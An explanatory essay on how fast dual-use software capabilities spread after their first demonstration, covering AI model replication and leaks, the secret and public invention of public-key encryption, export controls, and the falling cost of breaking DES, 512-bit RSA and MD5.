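# How fast dual-use software capabilities have spread after their first demonstration

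## How the spread of a software capability is measured

People have asked how long it takes others to match a dangerous software capability after one actor demonstrates it, first about code-breaking, malware and faked video, and now about AI models that find flaws in other people's programs. Most of these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve protective or ordinary purposes as well as harmful ones. A program that finds security holes helps both companies trying to close them and criminals trying to exploit them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper on governing the most capable AI models, adds that the harm often depends on circumstances the developer never sees. For example, the same copywriting ability can produce internal company memos or propaganda.

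Nonproliferation, a term from the control of nuclear weapons, is policy that tries to stop or slow the spread of a capability to more actors. Its value depends heavily on how much delay it adds and for whom. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding an AI model holds back only those who have no other route to something comparable. That may include a small hospital trying to defend its network but not a well-funded attacker, who may have several other routes.

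### Why nobody can recall a copy

Someone who shares software keeps their own copy and cannot take back the one they shared. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the "copy problem". Anyone who has downloaded a file can pass it on at practically no cost, and deleting the original from its host website does not remove the downloaded copies. Computer chips are easier to control because their owner can unplug them, and a program has to wait while another is occupying the chip.

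For an AI model, the important file contains the weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers and people use it through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests or shut the service down. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight releases as irreversible.

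Enriched uranium is the usual comparison. Sastry and colleagues describe how governments and international inspectors track who mines and enriches uranium and where it goes. They watch enrichment plants most closely, because enrichment capacity determines the "breakout time", the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. This system has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes, and it was somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on a physical bottleneck. A leaked bomb design is seldom enough, because whoever reads it still needs the uranium. Leaked model weights are more like the enriched uranium itself, because the expensive step, training, is already done and running the model takes far less computing power.

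A complement is anything besides the software that an actor needs to use it, such as computing power, a payment system or knowledge of the target. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommended at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. Commey observes that for anyone without such hardware, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable".

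### Three clocks

Three lags measure how fast a software capability spreads. Each starts at the first demonstration, the first known time someone made the capability work. The replication lag ends when an independent party matches the capability. The open-release lag ends when anyone can download a working version. The mass-use lag ends when people without special skill or money use the capability widely. These three events can happen in any order.

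One measure of spread is the open-release lag, the time between the announcement of a capability and the release of code that anyone can run. In November 2020, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind released the code in mid-July 2021 and published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, so the open-release lag was about seven and a half months.

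The replication lag depends on how close a match has to be. For AlphaFold 2, it was seven and a half months for a model that was nearly as good and two years for one that matched it. In July 2021, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, presented RoseTTAFold, which they had built "in the absence of a published method", working from the outline DeepMind gave at a conference. Its accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's but was, by their own account, still not as good. On 22 November 2022, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFold*, posted a model trained from scratch. In the journal version, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) report an average accuracy of 0.911 against AlphaFold 2's 0.913, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

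Even the two-year figure needs a qualification, because OpenFold was not wholly independent of AlphaFold 2. Its training data included AlphaFold 2's predictions for about 270,000 protein families. *OpenProteinSet* attributes this shortcut to the prohibitive cost of training the full model from scratch. OpenFold added the ability to make such a model. Biologists had been able to run AlphaFold 2 since 2021, but they could not retrain it for new tasks because DeepMind had withheld the necessary training code and data.

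The start of mass use is harder to date because that would require counts of users, which developers and researchers seldom have. The 2021 release came with predicted structures for nearly 250,000 proteins, according to *Where to From Here?*, and the free database has since grown to over 200 million predictions. A biologist with no programming skill could look up a protein there. For new sequences, a tool named ColabFold runs the program on Google's computers, so users need no computing resources of their own. The release dates of the database and ColabFold show only when easy use became possible.

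The time AlphaFold 3 took to spread depends on which users are counted. DeepMind introduced the model in May 2024 and released the code that November, but Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, noted that the licence barred commercial use and that researchers had to apply for the parameters. University laboratories could therefore apply to run it after six months, while drug companies had to wait for someone else to build a version they could use. MIT News reported that the restrictions set off a global race to do so, and researchers at MIT released their version, Boltz-1, before the end of the year.

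The starting date can change the measured lag just as much. DeepMind had its language model Gopher working by December 2020 and announced it a year later. If a competitor had matched Gopher in June 2022, the lag would have been eighteen months counted from when the model worked, or six months counted from the announcement. The longer lag measures how hard Gopher was to reproduce without help, and the shorter one measures how much warning the public had.

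Lags also differ between actors. Commey defines the relevant date as when a given actor can first use an adequate substitute, and lists the routes to it: independent development, theft, access through intermediaries, imitation of a hosted model, or a release by someone else. The first route to succeed sets the date, and a route succeeds only when the actor has everything it requires at the same time, such as both a model's weights and the chips to run them. If each route has a constant rate of success per year, these rates add. An actor with one route that takes two years on average and another that takes four has yearly rates of 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 0.75, so the average wait is sixteen months, shorter than for either route alone. Nobody has measured such rates for real attackers or defenders, and Commey's values are illustrative.

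### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as breaking a 512-bit encryption key. The frontier is the best performance anyone has shown at a given date. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that fears about terrorists and criminals concern fixed capabilities. Someone who wants a model's help in attacking a power grid needs a model good enough for that task, whether or not better ones exist.

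The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. According to the paper, the cost fell because the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation this task needed about every nine months. Over four years, these trends cut the cost by factors of 4 and about 40, or roughly 160 combined, which would take $1,000 down to about $6.

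As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect. A large developer can therefore stay ahead for years while everything it could do two years ago spreads to others. Latecomers do catch up on tasks where performance is near its maximum. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, which leaves the leaders little room to improve.

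Toner uses uranium to illustrate how the access effect affects nonproliferation. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would start by checking a few enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

When the leader is still improving, "behind" can mean several things. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between two AI developers, distinguishes the capability gap (the current difference in performance), the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) and the catch-up time (how long the leader could pause and still be ahead). If the leader gains ten points a month on a test, the follower gains five, and they are sixty points apart, the calendar lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The catch-up time is the more useful figure for someone worried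 about what the leader can do today, because the follower will be able to do the same in twelve months if its pace holds.

### The "time to proliferate" table

Anderljung and colleagues made an early and compact attempt to put numbers on all this for AI. Their table lists five cases.

| Case | Time to proliferate | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Immediate | NVIDIA published its generator of photorealistic faces in December 2018 and opened the code in February 2019 | Release |
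| AlphaFold 2 to OpenFold | About 2 years | Outside researchers trained an equally accurate model | Replication |
| GPT-3 to Gopher | About 7 months | DeepMind built a language model that beat OpenAI's on many tests | Replication, at first in private |
| LLaMA | About 1 week | Users posted weights that Meta had shared with approved researchers | Leak |
| ChatGPT to Alpaca | About 3 months | Stanford researchers trained a model on the outputs of an OpenAI model | Imitation |

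The rows in the table measure the time between different kinds of events. The lag for StyleGAN is "immediate" because it is counted from the day NVIDIA opened the code; counted from the first publication, the open-release lag is about two months. The week for LLaMA is how long a restricted file stayed restricted. It doesn't measure how long a competitor would have needed to build an equivalent. The seven months for Gopher end when DeepMind apparently had the model; the lag to its announcement was nineteen months. For AlphaFold 2, the table gives the replication lag and omits the release of working code in 2021, which is the earlier date and more relevant to someone who only wanted to use the program.

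Alpaca is the weakest row. The Stanford team trained LLaMA further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation, which gives one model some of another's abilities. This cost them less than $600, excluding what Meta had spent on training LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues define reproduction as reaching at least the original's performance, but they concede in a footnote that distillation fails to match the larger model, so Alpaca did not reproduce ChatGPT by their own definition.

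The median of the five values is three months, but this is not a reliable estimate of the typical time to catch up. Anderljung and colleagues caution that their examples are not necessarily typical, nor the earliest instances of spread. They separately estimate that within one to two years, others commonly reproduce or improve on models offered only through a developer's service. This estimate is the better guide to replication as of 2023 because it compares models of similar capability.

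### Secret firsts and missing copies

Secrecy biases any such list, however carefully its compilers choose the start and end points. Intelligence agencies and companies do not always announce what they can do, so the first known demonstration may come long after the real one, which makes the lag look too short. British government cryptographers, for instance, had public-key encryption years before academics published it. Secrecy on the follower's side makes the lag look too long, as Gopher's unannounced year shows, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

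The other bias is censoring. A capability that nobody has copied yet has no end date, so it is left out of a list of completed copies, and the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing. The bias is strongest for recent cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* first appeared in July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT, so a table published that month could not show a longer lag for ChatGPT, however hard it was to match. Anderljung and colleagues write that their examples demonstrate a "consistent history" of AI capabilities spreading, but a table that contains only capabilities that spread cannot show how consistently capabilities spread.

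Averaging only the capabilities that have been copied can greatly understate the lag. For example, if rivals copied five of ten capabilities after exactly one year and had not copied the other five after five years, this method would give a lag of one year. The standard correction also counts the waiting time of the uncopied capabilities. The ten then have a combined waiting time of 30 years (five times one, plus five times five) and five copies, or six years per copy. If the chance of copying is constant over time and the same for all ten, the estimated average lag is six years.

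That assumption is doubtful here, because five of the capabilities seem to be easy to copy and five hard, and no single average describes both groups. It is safer to record each uncopied capability as "longer than five years so far" and to look for how it differs from those that spread quickly.

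## Public-key encryption: invented in secret, rediscovered in public, then export-controlled

Cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption before academics published it. GCHQ has since released their internal reports, and comparing the dates of those reports with the dates of the academics' papers gives the replication lag almost to the month. Public-key encryption is dual-use because it protects bank transfers and private letters but also stops police and intelligence agencies from reading the messages of criminals and hostile governments.

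### One key to lock, another to unlock

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages needed the same secret key, a number that controls the scrambling. One of them had to get it safely to the other before they could start. Banks sent vetted dispatch riders across the country with padlocked briefcases, as Singh recounts in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, and the US government shipped keys by the ton. The number of keys also grew much faster than the network, because each pair of subscribers needed its own. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) counts n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n subscribers, so a hundred subscribers need about 5,000 keys and a thousand need about half a million.

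A public-key system gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, so its owner can print it in a directory. Only the private key decrypts, and it never leaves its owner. The best-known system is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. With very small numbers it works like this:

1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, p = 5 and q = 11, and multiplies them to get n = 55.
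2. The recipient picks a public exponent, e = 3, and publishes n and e.
3. The recipient works out a private exponent d, for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40. Since 3 × 27 = 81, d = 27 will do.
4. To send the message 7, the sender computes 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13.
5. The recipient raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 7.

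An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 13 but needs 27, and the obvious way to find it is to split 55 into its prime factors. This is easy for 55 but extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits long, although it has become easier over the years.

The same keys also produce signatures. To sign the number 13, the owner raises it to the 27th power and gets 7. Anyone can cube that 7, get 13 back, and conclude that the signer held the private key.

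### The secret sequence

James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, started from the armed forces' trouble with keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls believing, like everyone else, that secure communication required some shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the recipient of a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the speaker would need no key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

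Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that the same thing was possible with digital messages. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in a huge scrambled table and gives the entry to the sender. The sender uses that entry to find the right column of a second table, which encrypts the message. The recipient decrypts it using the original random number and a third table, built to undo the second. An eavesdropper with copies of all three tables would still have too many entries to search. The tables would be too large to build, so Ellis had shown only that a solution could exist.

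GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical version of public-key encryption for more than three years. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined in September 1973, heard about the problem from his mentor about six weeks later and solved it in half an hour, according to Singh (1999), *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), dated 20 November, describes a scheme in which the recipient publishes the product of two primes and the sender raises the message to the power of that product. Ellis calls this a special case of RSA, in which the exponent e equals the modulus n.

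Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and school friend of Cocks, distrusted the result and, while trying to find a flaw, found another method. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974), dated 21 January, describes an exchange in which the sender locks the message, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson later found a simpler method, now known as Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

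### The public sequence

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had no access to any of this. Diffie dates his discovery of the public-key concept to May 1975. He and Hellman wrote it up that December, circulated copies at once and presented it at a conference in June 1976. Like Ellis, they had the idea but no working example of the full system.

Hellman found a practical way for two parties to agree on a key one morning in May 1976. They openly agree on a prime and a base, say 23 and 5. One picks a secret number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The other picks 15 and sends the remainder for 5¹⁵, which is 19. The first then raises 19 to the 6th power, the second raises 8 to the 15th, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, their shared key. With large enough numbers, an eavesdropper who saw every message could not feasibly work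 out the key. Diffie and Hellman published the method that November in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA in an MIT memo dated 4 April 1977.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public research | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public-key concept | January 1970, Ellis's report | May 1975, Diffie | 5 years 4 months |
| RSA | 20 November 1973, Cocks's report | 4 April 1977, MIT memo | 3 years 4 months |
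| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Some time after Williamson's report of 21 January 1974 | May 1976, Hellman | Less than 2 years 4 months, if GCHQ was first |

The lag for the concept was six years and five months, measured to the June 1976 conference. On a stricter count, the lag in the first row might also be shorter, because Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, proposed a crude form of public key agreement for a course in the autumn of 1974. His lecturer couldn't follow the proposal and kept asking for rewrites until Merkle dropped the course.

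GCHQ's priority is least certain in the third row, because it depends on Ellis's account. *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) is the first GCHQ report to set out the simpler exchange. It is dated 10 August 1976, about three months after Hellman's discovery. Williamson calls the note "much-delayed", and Ellis writes that Williamson had the method much earlier and that he himself had often described it to colleagues.

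### Was there a leak?

There is strong evidence that the Stanford and MIT researchers did not learn of the British work. If they had, the lags would measure how quickly it leaked. Diffie says he began with two problems, key distribution and digital signatures, and the GCHQ reports do not mention signatures. The researchers also made their discoveries in the opposite order than GCHQ did, with key exchange first and RSA second. Singh judges their work "wholly independent".

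Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), summarises a memo of 15 October 1976 in which an NSA official assessed the damage. The official traced the idea from Williamson's 1974 paper to Diffie and Hellman's publications and concluded that it was no longer secret. Bomgardner calls Diffie and Hellman's disclosure "coincidental and inadvertent". The memo also shows that the NSA knew of the British work by 1976, although Singh dates this to the early 1980s.

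Some doubt remains about the GCHQ papers. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reported that the chair of the British Society for the History of Mathematics had complained that GCHQ posted web versions but refused to produce the originals. GCHQ's director later released facsimiles of Ellis's two 1970 papers, as Hannigan (2016) announced in *Front doors and strong locks*. The facsimiles settle the date of the concept but not the dates of Cocks's and Williamson's reports, although the NSA memo independently supports the existence of Williamson's 1974 paper.

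### What secrecy bought

GCHQ kept the method secret for 24 years after Cocks's report, but researchers outside the agency and its allies rediscovered it in less than four. GCHQ made little use of the method before then. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks said the agency looked seriously at building a system and decided, correctly in his view, that it would cost too much. The agency lacked the necessary computing power. Williamson estimated in 1976 that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, and admitted he had come to doubt the whole theory.

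The agencies cared more about keeping others from learning the method. Bomgardner reports that in 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key methods would improve commercial encryption devices and make interception harder. By that measure, secrecy delayed the problem by a few years, when most targets' computers would have been too slow to use the method anyway.

In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the security specialist Bruce Schneier accepts that GCHQ had the mathematics first but writes that the agencies "never understood its significance". Armies distribute keys down a chain of command and soldiers seldom need to write securely to strangers, so the military had no reason to look for a way to do it. Academics saw this use because businesses and private citizens need it constantly.

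Schneier is only partly right. He also writes that the British did not see their invention as a solution to key management, but Ellis set out to solve that problem, and in his 1970 report he named remote key setting as "one very profitable use". GCHQ did miss digital signatures and the civilian market. Diffie recalls that when they met in 1982, Ellis told him, "You did much more with this than we did". Ellis wrote in a classified memo on the meeting that he gave away practically nothing, so the remark may have been politeness.

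Secrecy also hurt the government's own side. A leading American designer of arms-control monitoring equipment told Campbell that he first learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American*, like everyone else, and started work immediately. By 1986, RSA was running in American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but Singh reports that his managers overruled him.

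GCHQ considered disclosure in the mid-1980s but backed off when a retired intelligence officer's memoir, *Spycatcher*, embarrassed the government. It finally disclosed the work because Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference on 18 December 1997, and someone might ask whether he had invented it. Ellis's history was online by 16 December, three weeks after he died, and Gutmann (1997) posted *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* to a cryptography mailing list that day.

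### From a published method to a program anyone could run

The first public-key program to spread widely among ordinary people was PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released free of charge in June 1991. That was fourteen years after the MIT memo and seventeen and a half years after Cocks's report, so the open-release lag was several times the replication lag.

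Part of the reason was again that few people owned a computer that could do the arithmetic quickly. Patents were also an obstacle, because two companies controlled the main American ones and anyone who wanted to use the methods in a product had to negotiate a licence. Zimmermann had no licence for RSA, and the dispute lasted until MIT began distributing a licensed version of his program in 1994.

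The US government had tried for years to slow publication by persuasion. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to restrict a paper by one of its scientists on fast encryption. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that a consultant named John Gilmore obtained a copy and sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites. Supporters of PGP likewise posted it on bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people outside the United States had copies almost at once. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, was largely the work of volunteers abroad, including Peter Gutmann, a New Zealander who later spread the news about GCHQ.

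Exporting strong encryption from the United States without a licence was illegal because the State Department classed it as a munition. US Customs investigated Zimmermann from 1993 and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP's supporters had found a way around the rules, which covered software on a disk but not a printed book. MIT Press published the source code in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a later version and turned it back into a working program. This method would not get around controls on AI chips, which are physical goods.

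### The export controls and who they delayed

The controls worked mainly by limiting key length. From 1992, American companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so no conceivable search could try every possible value of the 128-bit keys in domestic products. For RSA, where an attacker factors a number instead of trying every key, the export limit was 512 bits.

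Foreign suppliers soon offered encryption that American companies could not export. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, a team at George Washington University led by Lance Hoffman counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms.

The government was already loosening its export controls. In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. New rules then let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would give the authorities access to keys. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with any key length after a technical review.

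Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the count in 2016, when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* lists 865 products from 55 countries, 546 from outside the United States, and reports no difference in advertised strength between foreign and American products. The two surveys show that anyone determined to use encryption could do so. Neither survey counts users, so the products may have protected very few people.

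The best case for the controls is that most people use whatever their software does by default, and in the 1990s most of that software was American. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and one with 40-bit encryption abroad. Many Americans also used the weaker version because getting the stronger one took extra steps. Intelligence agencies that collect traffic in bulk benefit when millions of people use weak encryption, even if their most careful targets use PGP. A National Research Council committee concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad but had also made it scarcer in products available in the United States.

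How much of the delay the export controls caused is uncertain, because other obstacles disappeared at about the same time. The Diffie-Hellman patent expired in September 1997 and the RSA patent in September 2000, eight months after the main relaxation of the controls. In a 1997 article reproduced in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), Hellman said that critics of the patents would be proved right if public-key encryption suddenly blossomed after the first expiry, but he also blamed the export restrictions and slow standard-setting. The internet had also only just given most people a reason to encrypt anything. Public-key encryption took about eighteen years to reach mass use, counting from the MIT memo to the mid-1990s browsers that used it automatically. The controls can explain at most the strength of the encryption people had by then, not the eighteen-year lag.

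The weak versions remained in use after the rules that required them ended. Web servers kept support for "export-grade" encryption so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and few administrators switched it off. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening request to ask for export-grade RSA. The server would answer with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then factor the key in a few hours on about $100 of rented computing power. Since many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, factoring it once let the attacker decrypt many connections. About a quarter of all servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable when the flaw was announced, including the one for the NSA's public website.

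Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, which they published as *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). This time the flaw was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs was vulnerable. Repeating the attack took little computation, because most of the work depends only on the prime and many servers used the same one. After a week of preparation for a given 512-bit prime, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable sites shared one prime, preparing for that prime alone made it possible to break connections to about 7% of the million most popular websites.

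## Breaking ciphers: DES, 512-bit RSA and hash collisions

In 1999, 512-bit RSA keys protected online shops, and factoring one took hundreds of computers. By 2015, an attacker could factor one for about $100. The basic method was public the whole time, and the attack spread because it became cheaper. Most code-breaking spreads this way, though some attacks depend on a method that only a few people know. Code-breaking is therefore useful for measuring how fast the price of a fixed capability falls.

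### A method kept secret for sixteen years

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the main American cipher for civilian use from 1977 until the end of the century. An IBM team designed it with help from the NSA. DES uses a single 56-bit secret key and scrambles each block of a message in sixteen rounds.

Differential cryptanalysis is an attack on ciphers of this type. The attacker gets the target's system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the two outputs in each pair. Some output differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the pattern depends on the key, so the attacker can work out the key from enough pairs.

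Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC and found a way to break versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. The full sixteen-round version resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994, Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that his team at IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. Breaking the full version would require the target to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes (10¹⁵ bytes) of text chosen by the attacker.

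The NSA also knew about differential cryptanalysis, and IBM kept its design reasons secret after talks with the agency. The replication lag was about sixteen years, compared with three to five for GCHQ's main discoveries. One likely reason for the difference is that few people outside government studied this kind of cipher in the 1970s, whereas anyone building a network ran into the problem of distributing keys. DES was designed to resist the attack, which protected its users without their knowing it, but designers elsewhere lacked this knowledge. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the many similar ciphers that followed DES relied on ad hoc arguments "with no theoretical justification".

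### Trying every DES key

IBM's safeguards did not protect DES against an attacker who tried every key. The NSA had pressed IBM for a 48-bit key, and they compromised on 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find the right key in roughly a day, according to the textbook section *Breaking DES*. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described in detail a $1 million machine that would take 3.5 hours on average.

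In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, announced that it had built a machine to crack DES. John Gilmore, who had sent out the Xerox paper in 1989, led the project. According to EFF, the machine took less than a year to build and cost under $250,000. According to Rambus, a chip company, its more than 37,000 search units together tested 92 billion keys a second and passed likely ones to a PC for a stricter check.

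The machine won a public contest by decrypting the message "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys" in 56 hours. EFF's *Cracking DES* gives the previous record as 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. EFF was somewhat lucky, because the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives the machine's average search time as 4.5 days and its cost as $220,000.

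The price fell from $20 million to $250,000 over 21 years, a factor of 80, so it halved about every 3.3 years. But this compares an estimate with the price of a machine that someone built, and the 1977 machine would have been much faster. The last column of the table corrects for speed by multiplying each price by the average number of days needed to find a key.

| Year | Machine | Price | Average time per key | Price of one key a day |
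|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's estimate | $20 million | Half a day | $10 million |
| Mid-1980s | A design on paper | $1 million | Up to 2 weeks | $14 million |
| 1994 | Wiener's design on paper | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $150,000 |
| 1998 | EFF's working machine | $220,000 | 4.5 days | $1 million |

Adjusted for speed, the price fell tenfold between 1977 and 1998, halving every 6.3 years. Between 1977 and Wiener's design, it halved every 2.8 years. The true rate probably lies between the two, because paper designs tend to leave out costs, while EFF spent most of its money on research and design that a second machine would not have needed. These figures are not adjusted for inflation; doing so would make the fall steeper.

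Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows when a machine first cracked DES. EFF called its machine the first "unclassified" hardware for cracking DES, and the NSA could have afforded a $20 million machine in 1977. The Dr. Dobb's article argued that the real news was how long the government had denied that such machines were possible.

EFF published the chip designs and software in a book that same week, so the open-release lag from its own demonstration was close to zero. Building the machine still required a six-figure budget and a chip manufacturer. In 2012, fourteen years after EFF's machine, security researchers Moxie Marlinspike and David Hulton opened a web service that found a DES key within a day for about $200, so customers needed no hardware and little skill. By then most systems had moved to a stronger cipher.

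### 512-bit RSA

Breaking a DES key by brute force gets cheaper only when hardware improves. Breaking an RSA key means factoring a large number into its two primes, so it also gets easier whenever mathematicians find a better way to factor.

In 1994 a team factored a 129-digit number using computers volunteered over the internet, and concluded that any organisation with a few million dollars could break a 512-bit key, which has 155 digits. An international group publicly factored a 512-bit key for the first time on 22 August 1999. This took about half the computation they would have predicted from their own 140-digit record six months earlier, because they had improved one of the preparatory steps.

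| Year | Equipment | Time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | About 300 computers and a supercomputer | About 7 months | None |
| 2009 | One dual-core desktop | 73 days | None |
| 2013 | Rented cloud computers | 44 hours | $241 |
| 2015 | Rented cloud computers | Under 4 hours | $75 |
| 2022 | One six-core desktop | 4 days | None |

In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, used free software to factor the key with which Texas Instruments signed a calculator's operating system. Owners could then install their own operating systems. The 2015 team tuned two free factoring programs for Amazon's cloud so that a non-expert could run them. The capability took ten years to spread from a research group to a skilled hobbyist, and sixteen to reach someone with $75 and no special skill.

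On a desktop, the time to break a 512-bit RSA key fell from Moody's 73 days to the four reported in *How to crack RSA-512 on off-the-shelf hardware in 4 days* (2022), halving about every three years. The price of breaking a single key fell faster. If "a few million dollars" in 1994 meant three million, the price fell by a factor of 40,000 to $75 by 2015, halving about every sixteen months. Much of the difference arises because an attacker who wants one key can now rent many machines for four hours, whereas in 1994 an organisation would have had to buy them.

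The falling price was public and fairly predictable, but many defenders did not act on it. Two decades after the 1994 warning, the 2015 team still found hundreds or thousands of 512-bit keys in use for each of several purposes, including websites and email.

### Hash collisions and Flame

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. MD5, a hash function from 1991, produces 128-bit fingerprints. Digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if an attacker makes a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision) and gets someone to sign the harmless one, the signature is also valid for the harmful one. The attacker has to prepare both files, because a collision attack cannot match the fingerprint of a file that already exists.

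Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues in China presented the first MD5 collisions in August 2004. Their pairs were meaningless strings, and finding one took about an hour on a large IBM computer. By March 2006 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima could find one in under a minute on a laptop. Forging a useful document was harder. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how an attacker could take any two texts and add computed data to each until their MD5 hashes matched.

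In December 2008 a larger team that included all three used this method against the certificates that prove a website's identity. They used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. A commercial certificate authority signed the first, which was for an ordinary website. Because the fingerprints matched, the signature was also valid for the second, which let its holder act as a certificate authority and vouch for any website. The team warned browser makers in advance, gave the forged certificate an expiry date that had already passed, and withheld the details of their improvements to the method until the following year.

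In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program on computers in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, signed with a forged certificate. Its makers had exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still used MD5 more than three years after the 2008 demonstration. Stevens analysed the certificate and found that its collision came from an unpublished variant of the attack.

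The forged certificate dates from February 2010, fourteen months after the public demonstration, but that gap is not necessarily a replication lag. Flame's makers may have developed their own variant from the published papers, or they may have had a method before the academics did. The unpublished variant shows that they had their own expert cryptographers, so withholding the 2008 details would have done little to stop them.

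### Attacks found by AI systems in 2026

Until recently, finding a new attack took specialists months or years. In 2026 AI systems began to do it in days, so attacks are now becoming cheaper to discover as well as to use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company had not made generally available. Each cost about $100,000 in computing.

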